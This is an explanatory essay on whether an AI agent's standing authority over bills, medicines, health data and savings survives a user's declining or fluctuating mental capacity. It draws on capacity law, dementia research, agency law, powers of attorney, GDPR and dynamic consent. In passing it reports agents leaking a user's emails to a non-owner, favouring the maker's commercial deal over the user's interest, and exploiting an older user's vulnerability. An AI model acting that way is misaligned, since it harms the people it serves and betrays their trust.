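# Ongoing consent for AI agents whose users' mental capacity changes

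## Capacity, consent and AI agents that keep acting

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person (the user), such as paying bills, booking appointments or sending messages, over many steps and often while the user is doing something else. It acts under a grant, which is the authority the user gave it to do certain tasks, within certain limits, for some length of time. Ongoing consent is the question of whether that grant still holds months or years later. The question becomes hard when the user's mental capacity, meaning the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, has changed since the grant was made.

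Most of what we know about consent and changing capacity comes from experience with human delegates and capacity assessments. A durable power of attorney, for example, lets a chosen person keep acting after the person who signed it loses capacity, and doctors, courts and carers have spent decades working out when someone can still decide for herself. Researchers have tested very little of this knowledge on AI agents serving people with cognitive impairment, so applying it to these agents is an inference that is sometimes safe.

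### Ruth, an invented example

Ruth is an invented character. She is 74, lives alone in a rented flat and manages her affairs well when she sets up an AI agent and gives it four jobs:

- pay the rent each month
- reorder her medicines before they run out
- share her health data with her son
- move money between her current account and her savings as the balance rises and falls

Later that year a memory clinic diagnoses her with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves everyday life largely intact. Two years later, an infection puts her in hospital, where she develops delirium, a sudden, intense confusion. She recovers and goes home. By her early eighties she has moderate dementia, and nobody has changed the agent's settings in all that time.

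### What makes consent valid

Medical ethics usually treats a person's consent as valid when she has the relevant information, chooses voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a checklist, used by many clinicians, that splits the information condition in two, requiring that someone disclose the facts and that the person understand them.

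Ruth's consent can be missing or invalid even when she has full mental capacity. If the company behind her agent never explains that her son will receive every test result as well as her appointment times, she has not consented to that sharing. If her son set the agent up and threatened to stop visiting unless she agreed, her consent is not valid because she did not give it freely. A clearer explanation can supply the missing information, and a private conversation may relieve the pressure. But lost capacity sometimes cannot be restored, and then someone else has to decide.

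### How assessors test capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test in England and Wales. Under section 3, a person cannot make a decision for herself if she is unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching the decision, or communicate the decision by some means. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. A person who can follow an explanation of the information in simple language or pictures counts as understanding it, so Ruth's failure to follow a company's terms of service would not prove that she lacks capacity.

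Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only if their inability to make a decision results from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. Everyone must assume that an adult has capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. Others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to do so, and an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. Joddrell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding capacity and decision-making issues in dementia care*, advise nurses to ask whether the person can make the decision before asking about any impairment, and to check that they grasp the salient facts rather than every detail. The main official Code of Practice dates from 2007, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy, in *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*,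 warns that professionals should depart from it where later case law has superseded it.

Under the rule on retention, a person who can remember the information only briefly may still have capacity, even if she forgets it after deciding. That is sensible for a decision about a vaccination, but it has an odd result when the decision gives an AI agent standing authority. Ruth could validly authorize her agent on Monday and have no idea by Thursday that it exists. Her consent was valid when she gave it, but she no longer has any practical way to check it or take it back.

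*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988), which has greatly influenced American practice, lists four skills drawn from the legal standards for competence: communicating a choice, understanding relevant information, appreciating one's situation and its consequences, and manipulating information rationally. This list overlaps heavily with section 3 of the Act, but the Act makes retention a separate item, while the American model includes appreciation, which means roughly that the person believes the facts apply to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who can repeat her surgeons' view that her gangrenous feet may kill her, yet talks about what she will do once they have healed. A user could fail in the same way over money, reciting the balance of a nearly empty savings account while planning as if it were full.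 Under the English test, that failure would probably count as an inability to use or weigh the information.

Clinicians can score the four abilities with a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. But Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* that the tool has no validated cut-off scores, and its creators did not mean the scores to settle whether a patient has capacity. The abilities come in degrees, but a human assessor has to reach a yes-or-no verdict because somebody must hold the authority to decide. So there is no agreed score threshold that software could apply, whatever it might detect by screening a user's conversation.

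Philosophers also disagree about whether higher-stakes decisions should require greater ability. On one view, Ruth needs more ability to approve a transfer of all her savings than to approve the rent, because a mistake would do her more harm. Critics reply that a person's abilities do not change with the consequences of failure. A cook who gets nine omelettes in ten right does so whether breakfast or a place at chef school depends on it. The dispute may matter less in Ruth's case, because the savings decision involves more facts and more distant consequences, which make it harder on either view.

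### Why a diagnosis is not incapacity

Under section 2 of the Act, a person cannot be found to lack capacity merely because of their age, or because of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. The evidence partly supports this rule.

Lui, Lam and colleagues studied older people in Hong Kong for *Structured Assessment of Mental Capacity to Make Financial Decisions*. Geriatric psychiatrists who did not know the participants' diagnoses interviewed them and used the section 3 criteria to judge whether each could make everyday financial decisions, such as paying bills. According to the review *Let Us Talk Money*, the psychiatrists judged 98% of the cognitively normal group competent, compared with 95% of those with mild cognitive impairment and about 53% of those with mild Alzheimer's disease. A companion study, *Capacity to make decisions on medication management*,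 found 96% of people with mild cognitive impairment competent to make decisions about medicines. The patients in the financial study averaged three years of schooling or less, so the exact percentages may not apply to other populations.

Ruth's bank could therefore learn almost nothing from her clinic letter about whether she can still manage the rent. A diagnosis of mild Alzheimer's would be more informative, since nearly half of that group could not make such decisions, but the odds for any one person would still be close to even. The bank would have good reason to check her capacity, but too little evidence to draw a conclusion about it.

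Vossberg and colleagues compared 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy controls on a hypothetical treatment decision to see which abilities decline first. They found a significant difference only in understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 points out of 6 and the controls 5.50. Scores for appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice did not differ significantly. But with so few participants the study could easily have missed real differences, and nearly everyone scored full marks on appreciation, so it is better evidence that understanding declines early than that the other abilities are preserved. Patients who were also shown a brain scan, a chart of the drug's effect and the medicine box to help them scored no better than those who were not, though the scan and the chart may have confused them.

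A person's capacity also varies by decision. Dementia UK's *Mental capacity and decision-making*, a guide for families, gives the example of someone who can choose what to buy from the shops but cannot decide whether to sell her home. Schou-Juul, Gordijn and colleagues (2026) make the same point for professional carers in *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making*. Neither a dementia diagnosis nor a neuropsychological test score identifies competence, which depends on the task and may change over time, so they describe consent as a process. If an AI agent has four jobs, its user may have the capacity to consent to some but not others, and that capacity may change at different times for each job.

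### Four patterns of change

**Gradual decline** is what most people picture. The review *Cognitive, Emotional, and Daily Functioning Domains Involved in Decision-Making* describes research that tested people with mild cognitive impairment every year for six years. They slowly lost knowledge of their own assets, skill with investment decisions and basic money skills, and the most notable loss was in financial judgment. This can be hard to notice from outside, because a person may still count change and read bills correctly while her judgment about a large transfer is failing. The change also doesn't happen on a single day, so any date that a bank or a software company picks will be somewhat arbitrary.

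**Fluctuation within a single day** is typical of dementia with Lewy bodies, the second most common type of dementia after Alzheimer's. Up to 90% of people with it have swings in attention and alertness, according to Matterson, Wilson-Menzfeld and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances*. The team interviewed seven carers, all spouses. One said her husband might be fine in the morning and confused by the afternoon, and another counted five to seven episodes a day. Seven interviews cannot show how common each pattern is, but they do show that a single check would reveal little. A clinician interviewed for *Healthcare decision-making capacity in old age* saw a patient who barely spoke and could not decide at one appointment, but asked questions and made decisions at another. Good practice is to ask when the person is at their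 best, but an AI agent that asks for approval whenever a task comes up does not time its requests this way.

**Temporary loss** of capacity has a cause that may pass, and delirium is the standard example. *Long-term clinical outcomes of delirium after hospital discharge* (Tesfaye, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that delirium affects fewer than one in 200 people in the community but up to 60% of older people in hospital. The Act covers temporary as well as permanent impairment, so Ruth may lack capacity in the full legal sense while she is on the ward. Dementia UK advises carers to postpone a decision if it can wait until the person recovers. Some of Ruth's decisions can wait, though her rent can't be delayed for long.

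Not everyone recovers from delirium. *The prognosis of delirium in older outpatients* followed 85 patients, in their mid-eighties on average. After three months the delirium had cleared in 45, persisted or come back in 19, and 12 had died; the researchers could not revisit the other nine. Tesfaye and colleagues pooled 23 studies and found that people who had delirium in hospital had about 5.4 times the odds of later developing dementia. Some of them may already have been developing it. Either way, discharge from hospital is weak evidence that a user has returned to her previous mental state.

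**Recovery** deserves more attention than it gets. *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition* (Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues, 2025) reports on 380 residents of the Japanese town of Hisayama who had mild cognitive impairment. Within five years, 31% had returned to normal cognition. Among those under 75, Ruth's age group at her diagnosis, 51% had returned to normal and 15% had developed dementia. The improvement often did not last. Of those who had recovered by the middle survey, 48% were still normal five years later and a third had returned to mild impairment.

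Those figures measure cognition, which is only a proxy for capacity. Evidence on capacity itself comes from psychiatry. The review *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* describes British research in which 83% of psychiatric inpatients who lacked capacity to make treatment decisions on admission had regained it after a month of treatment. These patients did not have dementia, and we should not expect such a rate in moderate Alzheimer's disease. Still, a system that can reduce a user's control but never restore it would be wrong for a sizeable number of people.

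### What a persistent agent adds to a one-off consent

A patient consents to an operation once, and the surgeon performs it once, usually soon afterwards. If the patient becomes confused on the morning of surgery, someone in the room may notice. A persistent AI agent extends the time between decision and action from hours to years, often with nobody present to notice if the user becomes confused.

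Part of the reason is technical. The agent holds stored permissions, such as a saved card or an access token, which is a digital credential that the bank's computers accept without the user having to approve again. A token records that Ruth once consented, but not whether she is able to consent today. Scheduled actions also run without a step at which anyone might check. The rent goes out on the first of the month whether Ruth is well or delirious, and the payment looks the same either way.

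Bank standing orders already work like this, and few people worry about them. But a standing order has one payee and one amount, while Ruth's agent has discretion. It chooses which pharmacy to use when hers is out of stock, which parts of her record count as health data, and how much of her money to move. The more it chooses, the less her original decision determines what it does, and the more the arrangement relied on her continued supervision to keep the agent acting as she wished.

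Many agents also keep notes on a user's preferences and apply them in later sessions. For someone losing capacity, these notes could be a valuable record of what she cared about when she was well. But if Ruth, delirious on the ward, types that her son is a thief and must be told nothing, the agent may save that as a preference and keep acting on it after she has recovered and forgotten writing it.

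An agent also takes actions she never sees. To reorder one medicine, it may read her messages, open her health record, compare suppliers and pass her address to another company's software, then tell her only that the tablets are on their way. A healthy user rarely inspects those steps either, but she could, and she would probably react if something went wrong.

Commercial services for older people and their carers are often more limited than Ruth's agent. HealthAgent, a membership service for family carers, has a human navigator who chases prescription refills and doctors' follow-ups while AI handles work in the background, according to *HealthAgent* (Clark, 2026), a post that the company paid for. *What makes AI useful for older adults?* (Green, 2026), a newspaper article from a commercial content team, mentions Hello Robot's AI-powered robots, which help people at home with tasks such as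 prescribed exercises. It also quotes Jeff Gray, the founder of AgeTech Atlanta, on how cautious care providers remain about letting AI deal directly with the people in their care. Neither article describes an agent with standing authority over someone's money. But general-purpose agents have no upper age limit, and a user who sets one up at 74 may keep using it.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to keep acting on consent that no longer holds. Ruth, who is in her early eighties and has moderate dementia, may no longer understand that her son can read her medical record or that money is leaving her savings. If the agent carries on, it is exercising her authority when she no longer understands what she authorized. This error is easy to make because the software runs until someone stops it, and the legal presumption of capacity, which exists to protect her, gives a company a respectable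 reason not to ask whether she still understands.

The other is to take control from someone who can still decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious moral failure too, since it deprives a person of the power to direct her own life. It is also likely, because people in caring roles often underestimate what someone with dementia can contribute, as Joddrell and colleagues note, and a company worried about liability has its own reasons to act early. If Ruth's bank had frozen the agent when the clinic first diagnosed mild impairment, it would have overridden a woman who could very probably still manage her bills, judging by the Hong Kong figures, and who had about an even chance of returning to normal cognition within five years.

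Stopping the agent can also harm the user. If it suspends everything at Ruth's first confused message from the hospital ward, her rent goes unpaid and her tablets do not arrive. When she comes home, she has to prove to a support desk that she has capacity, even though the law already presumes it.

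## What happens to an AI agent's legal authority when its user loses capacity

If Ruth had given her four jobs to a neighbour instead of to software, agency law, which governs people who act for others, would determine whether the neighbour could carry on after Ruth lost capacity. The person who gives the authority is the principal. Lawyers call the person who receives it an agent, but because Ruth's agent is software, this section calls a human one a "delegate". Courts and legislatures have relaxed the rule on incapacity considerably over the past century, almost always with human delegates in mind. Whether any of this law applies to an AI agent is a separate question.

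### The old rule: authority ends at once

At common law, the law that judges make case by case, a principal's loss of capacity automatically ended the delegate's authority, whether or not the delegate knew. The leading English case is *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), in which a firm of solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had lost capacity. The Court of Appeal held that their authority had ended anyway, and ordered them to pay the other side's costs because they had acted as if they still had it. CLIC's *Agency*, a legal guide for the public in Hong Kong, still cites the case as the rule for ordinary agencies.

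American law was similar. Mukatis (1983) explains in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* that the second Restatement of Agency (1958), a summary of case law that courts often follow, gave the principal's incapacity the same effect on a delegate's authority as death. Either one generally ended the authority without notice to anyone. *Diminished Client Capacity*, an article for attorneys, calls this approach harsh because it undid later transactions even when neither the delegate nor the other party had notice of the incapacity.

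Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, traces the rationale for the rule to the principal's control over her delegate. His acts bind her because she exercises her own freedom of choice through him and can approve or disapprove of what he does. When she can no longer do that, the reason for binding her is gone. This describes Ruth's position in her early eighties fairly well.

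In practice many courts upheld what delegates had done. In 1965 Lionel Campbell, aged 62 and healthy, gave his son a power of attorney to do anything Campbell could do himself. Eleven years later Campbell had a brain haemorrhage. The next day his son used Campbell's money to buy a US Treasury bond with a face value of $200,000, for about $155,000 by Meiklejohn's estimate. The government would accept such bonds at face value as payment of tax on a dead owner's estate. Campbell died 23 days after the purchase, and the government refused the bond, arguing that his incapacity had ended the son's authority. The court sided with the estate, which probably saved about $20,000. It stressed that the son could not have known the day after the haemorrhage how long his father's incapacity would last.

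The timing of the lawsuit seems to have mattered. When asked in advance whether a delegate should keep representing an incapacitated principal, the courts in Meiklejohn's survey said no. In 1934, for example, a California court upheld an order stopping a son from interfering with the property of his 87-year-old father, who had earlier put him in charge of the family business. If judges treated AI agents the same way, the payments Ruth's agent has already made would be more likely to stand than the ones it is about to make.

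### The softer rule: authority lasts until someone has notice

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) dropped the rule that a delegate's authority ends automatically when the principal loses capacity. Under section 3.08, losing the capacity to do an act still ends the delegate's authority to do it, but the termination takes effect only when the delegate has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. The same test protects a third party, such as a bank, that deals with the delegate.

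This rule fits the facts about capacity much better. It applies to each act separately, so a neighbour could lose the authority to manage Ruth's savings but keep the authority to pay her rent. Authority also continues through delirium, since nobody can have notice that a temporary loss is permanent. The rule is harder to apply to Lewy body dementia. Someone who can make decisions on most mornings but few afternoons has arguably not lost capacity permanently, so her delegate's authority might continue for years while she understands less and less of what he does.

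A drawback is that a neighbour who sits by Ruth's hospital bed and can see that she is delirious keeps his authority. Section 3.09 partly addresses this, because authority also ends when circumstances should lead the delegate to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to his acting. Ruth would presumably still want her rent paid while she was ill, but she might well not want a large, unusual transfer that she had no chance to discuss.

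US statutes add a second protection, for people who act without knowing that someone has lost capacity. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to adopt. A power of attorney is a written grant of authority to act in the place of someone, called the principal, and the human who receives it is the attorney. Under Section 110(e), a power that would normally end when the principal loses capacity continues for an attorney, or anyone else, who acts in good faith "without actual knowledge of the incapacity", and their actions bind the principal. The South Dakota Legislature's *An Act to adopt the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* reproduces this section, the Virginia Code contains the same provision, and the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* has a close equivalent.

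The two tests can produce different results. A son who sees his mother delirious has actual knowledge of her incapacity, so section 110(e) no longer protects him, but he has no notice that the incapacity is permanent. A son who ignores several plain warnings may have notice without actual knowledge, because notice in American agency law includes having reason to know a fact.

Under the Uniform Act, a person counts as incapacitated if an impairment leaves her unable to manage her property or business affairs "even with the use of technological assistance". The drafters were almost certainly not thinking of language models in 2006, but if software explained a bill to Ruth so that she could weigh it and choose, she might not be incapacitated for that purpose. She would not have the same argument if the software decided for her.

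English law has relaxed the rule less evenly. The Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects attorneys, and the people they deal with, who do not know that a power has ended, but only for formal powers of attorney. Peter Watts, an editor of the textbook *Bowstead and Reynolds on Agency*, has argued that the common law should not treat a delegate's authority as ended when the delegate does not know of the principal's incapacity. The rule for contracts people make in person supports him. If Ruth lacks capacity and orders a carpet herself, the contract binds her unless the seller knew of her condition. It would be odd for the same contract to fail because she ordered through a neighbour who, like the seller, did not know of it.

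### Durable and springing powers

A durable power of attorney stays in force after the person who granted it loses capacity. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006)* (2023), it entered US model law in 1969 as a cheap option for people whose assets were too modest to justify a trust or a guardianship. Guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage a person's affairs, had a reputation for being expensive and humiliating.

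Under the earlier US rule, a power of attorney survived the signer's incapacity only if the document said so. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) reversed this default in 2006, on the assumption that most people who sign one want protection against guardianship. In a state with the newer rule, a power that does not mention incapacity therefore survives it. In England, a lasting power of attorney also survives incapacity, but it must be made on a prescribed form and registered with a public office before anyone can use it. An ordinary English power ends when the donor loses capacity.

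A durable power removes the gap in authority but leaves the attorney with the most freedom when the principal is least able to supervise him. NCCUSL acknowledges in its comments that attorneys will probably act when the principal cannot monitor them, and the Act imposes duties to compensate. Under section 114 an attorney must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must act in good faith, stay within his authority and, unless the document provides otherwise, keep records and act loyally. He may make gifts or delegate his powers only if the document expressly allows it. Spouses, descendants, caregivers and certain public agencies can ask a court to review his conduct, but all these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem.

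A springing power of attorney takes effect later, usually when the principal loses capacity. It suits people who want a plan in place but would rather not give anyone access to their money while they are well. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which a woman's power of attorney took effect only if her treating physician certified in writing that she was mentally incapacitated.

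Proving that the event has happened can be difficult. Under section 109 of the Uniform Act, the principal can name someone to decide whether it has. If she names nobody, a physician or licensed psychologist must make the finding in writing. Ruth's rent is due on the first of the month, but the appointment might not be until the ninth. If her capacity declines gradually, there is also no obvious date for the finding. Section 109 has no procedure for suspending the power if she recovers, although a principal who regains capacity can revoke it. Some lawyers combine the two types. *Financial Powers of Attorney*, a Colorado practice guide, gives the example of a power that is effective immediately for a spouse but springs into effect only later for the substitute.

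Most people who set up an AI agent do none of this. The permissions take effect as soon as the user accepts them, and the settings usually contain nothing about incapacity. In practice, the software behaves as if the permissions were durable, though nobody has decided that they should be.

### What a company knows when only software has read the messages

The modern rules depend on what someone knew, which makes them awkward to apply when software handles the correspondence. Suppose in March, Ruth asks her agent six times in one day whether the rent has gone out. In April, the agent reads a letter from the memory clinic and puts her next appointment in her calendar. In May, her son forwards a court order declaring that she cannot manage her finances, and the agent files it with her other documents. No employee of the company that runs the agent has seen any of these messages.

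On a strict reading, the company knows nothing, because knowledge is a state of a human mind. Section 119(f) of the Uniform Act gives this reading some support. It says that an organisation that works through employees lacks actual knowledge of a fact if the employee conducting the transaction lacks it. But the rule covers only organisations asked to accept a notarized power of attorney, such as a bank branch, and its drafters evidently had in mind an employee dealing with someone in person. No employee conducts an automated payment. Extending the rule to AI agents would create a poor incentive, because a company could stay ignorant by keeping its staff away from the messages.

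Treating the company as knowing the contents of every stored message would be no better. Confused messages can come from users who are tired or joking, or from grandchildren using their tablets, so the company would have good reason to suspend thousands of capable people.

The notice standard offers a more workable middle course. Courts could reasonably treat a company as having notice of information its software used, such as the clinic letter, and of anything that arrived through a channel it set up for reporting problems. They should also treat an alert from the company's own monitoring system as notice, even if nobody opened it. This is an argument for how courts might extend the rule, since the existing texts do not mention software that reads. One objection is that this would penalize companies for monitoring. A legislature could address that by requiring some minimum channel for reports.

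Under section 3.08, the repeated questions in March would not count as notice, because they do not show a permanent loss of capacity. The clinic letter would not count either, since a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment does not show incapacity. The court order would count. The knowledge rule would therefore rarely require a company to act on subtle signs of decline, but the company would have very little excuse for missing a court order in its own files.

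### Whether software can be an agent in law

This section has so far assumed that the rules for delegates could apply to an AI agent, but most of the texts suggest otherwise. The Uniform Act defines an agent as a "person" to whom a principal has granted authority, and a person as an individual, a company, a public body or another legal or commercial entity. Software is none of these. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports that this appears to be the consensus and quotes the third Restatement's comment that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

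The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, uses "electronic agent" to mean only an automated tool that can start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing it. Under the Act, two such tools can form a contract even if no human knew of the terms. The official comments describe the program as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person is generally responsible for the results.

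If Ruth's AI agent is a tool, it has no legal authority of its own that her incapacity could end. Its payments are Ruth's acts, just as a letter she types is hers. Section 3.08 and section 110(e) don't directly help the company either, because they protect delegates and the people who deal with them. Courts would instead have to decide whether an instruction Ruth gave while she had capacity still counts as her decision years later. It plausibly does for a fixed rent payment, but this is much less clear for a recent choice the software made using information she never saw.

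Kolt cites scholars who have challenged the consensus, arguing that agency law already covers delegates who have discretion and sometimes depart from their instructions. Kolt also notes that the Restatement's comment begins with the words "at present". One compromise would apply agency law more fully as software becomes more autonomous, but Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful at that point because applying it presumes that the AI system can bear responsibility itself. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as their access to information that users lack, without deciding whether the law formally applies.

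Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, also treat agency law as a guide to design. They imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the $450 one because the agent's maker has a deal with the seller. A human delegate who did that would breach the duty of loyalty, and the user might never learn about the lower price. But they caution against equating software with a human delegate, because the threat of fines or prison cannot deter software.

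In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue more firmly against applying agency law directly, because an agency relationship needs two consenting parties and software cannot consent. They would control AI agents partly through APIs, the interfaces through which one company's computers accept requests from another's software. A bank could, for instance, refuse any transfer above a set amount, however the agent came to request it. That would limit the damage an agent could do to Ruth's savings, but nobody could tell from the limit whether she still wanted a permitted transfer. Desai and Riedl themselves quote a Restatement comment under which a principal's control depends on her still being able to assess the delegate, instruct him and end the relationship, and a spending cap does not restore any of those abilities.

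*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues against treating software as a legal agent because AI agents can fulfil none of the duties a legal agent owes, which are loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Loyalty is a problem because the model's trainer, the company hosting it and the application's developer all shape its behaviour, along with the user. Outsiders can influence it too. In one test the paper describes, AI agents disclosed 124 emails, whose contents included bank details and medical records, after someone who was not the owner made the request sound urgent.

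Their argument is especially strong for users without capacity. A durable power is tolerable because the attorney's duties partly replace the principal's supervision. If software cannot owe those duties, letting its authority survive the user's loss of capacity would remove the supervision without replacing it. Desai and Riedl point out that developers can require software to report information to its user, and that software has less room to disobey than a human. This partly answers the argument on disclosure. It should work for a list of payments, but Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI agent has enough access to its own reasoning to explain why it made them.

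Unlike the software, the company behind it is a "person" under the Uniform Act. The Act covers any record, including an electronic one, that grants authority to act in the principal's place, even if it doesn't use the words "power of attorney". An electronic symbol can count as a signature. Someone could therefore argue that Ruth's signup page made the company her attorney, with duties of good faith and loyalty and with authority that survives her incapacity by default. This reading is speculative, and a company would reply that it sold her a tool and never agreed to represent her. But it would be unappealing for a company to claim the durable authority while rejecting the duties.

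Whatever label the courts choose, some human or company is likely to remain responsible. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that access credentials under current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it.

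### Contracts and necessaries

A contract can be enforceable even when the agent's authority to make it is doubtful. In English law, a contract that Ruth makes without capacity normally binds her unless the other side knew she lacked capacity, in which case she can set the contract aside. When her agent deals with a shop's software, there may be no human on either side who knew, which again raises the question of whether information held by software counts as knowledge.

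Under section 7 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person who lacks capacity to contract for necessary goods or services must still pay a reasonable price for them. "Necessary" means suitable to the person's condition in life and to their actual requirements when they receive the goods or services. American law has a similar obligation. Meiklejohn notes that some lawyers explained it by calling the buyer an "agent by necessity", while others, more convincingly, described a duty that the law imposes regardless of any agreement. The rule exists to make sellers willing to supply people who cannot contract.

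Under this rule, if Ruth's agent orders the tablets she needs, the pharmacy can recover only a reasonable price, even if the agent accepted a higher one. If the agent keeps reordering on schedule while three unopened boxes sit in her cupboard, the fourth box probably isn't necessary, because necessity depends on what she requires at the time. The rule covers only who must pay. It does not authorize the agent to place the order or take money from her account.

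### EU rules on data and vulnerability

Ruth's agent shares health data as well as spending money. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers that sharing. The company will often need explicit consent for health data. Where a company relies on consent, Article 7(3) lets the person withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier sharing unlawful. The United Kingdom's version of the regulation keeps the same withdrawal rule.

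No provision in the regulation ends consent when a person loses capacity. Its main protection is the right to withdraw consent, but Ruth must exercise that right herself, and she cannot easily withdraw consent to an arrangement she has forgotten. Article 9 allows the use of health data without consent to protect someone's vital interests when she is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That could justify sending Ruth's medication list to a hospital in an emergency, but not sending every routine test result to her son.

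Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that pays an old user's rent does not do this. An agent that learned that Ruth agrees to almost anything late in the day, and offered her costly subscriptions then, might well be banned, even if nobody had designed it to do so. The article does not make a grant of authority expire, so it gives little protection against an agent that faithfully follows instructions its user no longer understands.

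### Ruth's rent and her savings

Suppose first that Ruth's son holds a durable power of attorney over her finances, which in England means a registered lasting power of attorney. He can pay the rent himself or have the AI agent pay it. Either way, the authority is now his, and the agent is a tool he uses to carry out his duties. It is safer for him to give the agent a new instruction in his own name, because his appointment does not by itself make Ruth's old settings his decision.

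The son needs to watch the savings more closely. Moving money between two accounts that both belong to Ruth is usually harmless, but the agent could still lock up cash she needs for care. Under the Uniform Act, the son must act with ordinary care and keep a record of transactions, so he could not safely let the agent run for a year without checking it. If the agent's maker counts as a separate person exercising the son's powers, the son may also need express permission to delegate them. If the agent moves any of Ruth's money to him, that is a gift, which requires express authority under the Uniform Act. English law limits an attorney's gifts to modest ones on customary occasions or to charities, unless a court approves more.

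Suppose nobody holds a power of attorney for Ruth. She signed the lease when she had capacity and still lives in the flat, so she owes the rent whether or not her agent has authority to pay it. Paying a debt she really owes leaves her no worse off, and courts would have little reason to undo the payment. The practical danger is that the bank learns of her incapacity and freezes her account. Her son would then need authority from a court or another official source to unfreeze it, since being her son would not be enough.

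The savings transfers have much weaker support. Under the old common-law rule, the authority for them ended when Ruth lost the capacity to make that kind of decision. By analogy with section 3.08, it would continue until someone had notice that the loss was permanent or that a court had ruled on it. On the tool view, the answer depends on whether an instruction she gave at 74 covers a choice the software makes when she is 82. The law on debts and necessaries does not help, because she owes nobody these transfers. A court might let past transfers stand, particularly if the money never left her name. But once the company has notice that Ruth has permanently lost the capacity to manage her savings, none of these approaches gives it a good basis for letting the agent choose the next transfer.

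## Dynamic consent: asking again as circumstances change

The legal case for Ruth's savings transfers is weak because it rests on an instruction she gave at 74 and has not looked at since. One remedy is to ask her again from time to time, while she can still answer. Medical researchers have built systems that do this with their volunteers, an approach called dynamic consent. The systems keep people informed over the years and let them review, change or withdraw their earlier choices.

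### Where the idea came from

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for research. Donors sign up before much of this research is planned, so they cannot know exactly what they are agreeing to. Contacting every donor before each new study is slow and expensive, and some will have moved house. Many biobanks instead use broad consent, in which donors accept general rules and let the biobank choose the studies.

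Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (*Dynamic consent*, 2014) wanted to give donors more say without that expense. Their idea grew out of EnCoRe, a project that ran from 2008 to 2012 and involved three Oxford biobanks. Through a website or app, a donor could agree to everything, have the biobank ask her about each study, or set different rules for different kinds of research. She could also change her mind later. Software would attach her choices to her data, so that any laboratory receiving the data would also receive the limits on its use.

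*Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, which concerns South Africa, describes a repeating cycle. A researcher explains the project, and the volunteer agrees or refuses. Later the researcher reports findings or proposes a new use, and the volunteer can renew her consent, change it or withdraw. The researcher then adjusts the work to her answer. The cycle depends on a good record. In *Dynamic Consent*, Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues (2017) note that volunteers can look up their past and current decisions, and that auditors no longer have to search through paper files.

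### Ten years in South Tyrol

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. It recruited 13,393 adults in a rural valley in northern Italy over seven years. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes how the consent process works.

Volunteers first fill in the consent form on a screen at the study centre. To take part, they must agree to some items, such as giving blood. If they refuse one of these, an assistant explains it and checks whether they understood the question. They can decide freely on other items, including whether outside institutions may use their data and which genetic results they want to hear about, and can change these choices later on a password-protected page or by telephone. The study keeps them informed through newsletters and public meetings.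 A short film replaced most of the assistants' spoken introduction, cutting it from about 20 minutes to five, and the assistants thought people understood the study better afterwards.

Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people, about one in 600, changed any of their choices. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, though one came more than five years later. In a 2014 survey, volunteers said they valued being able to change their minds.

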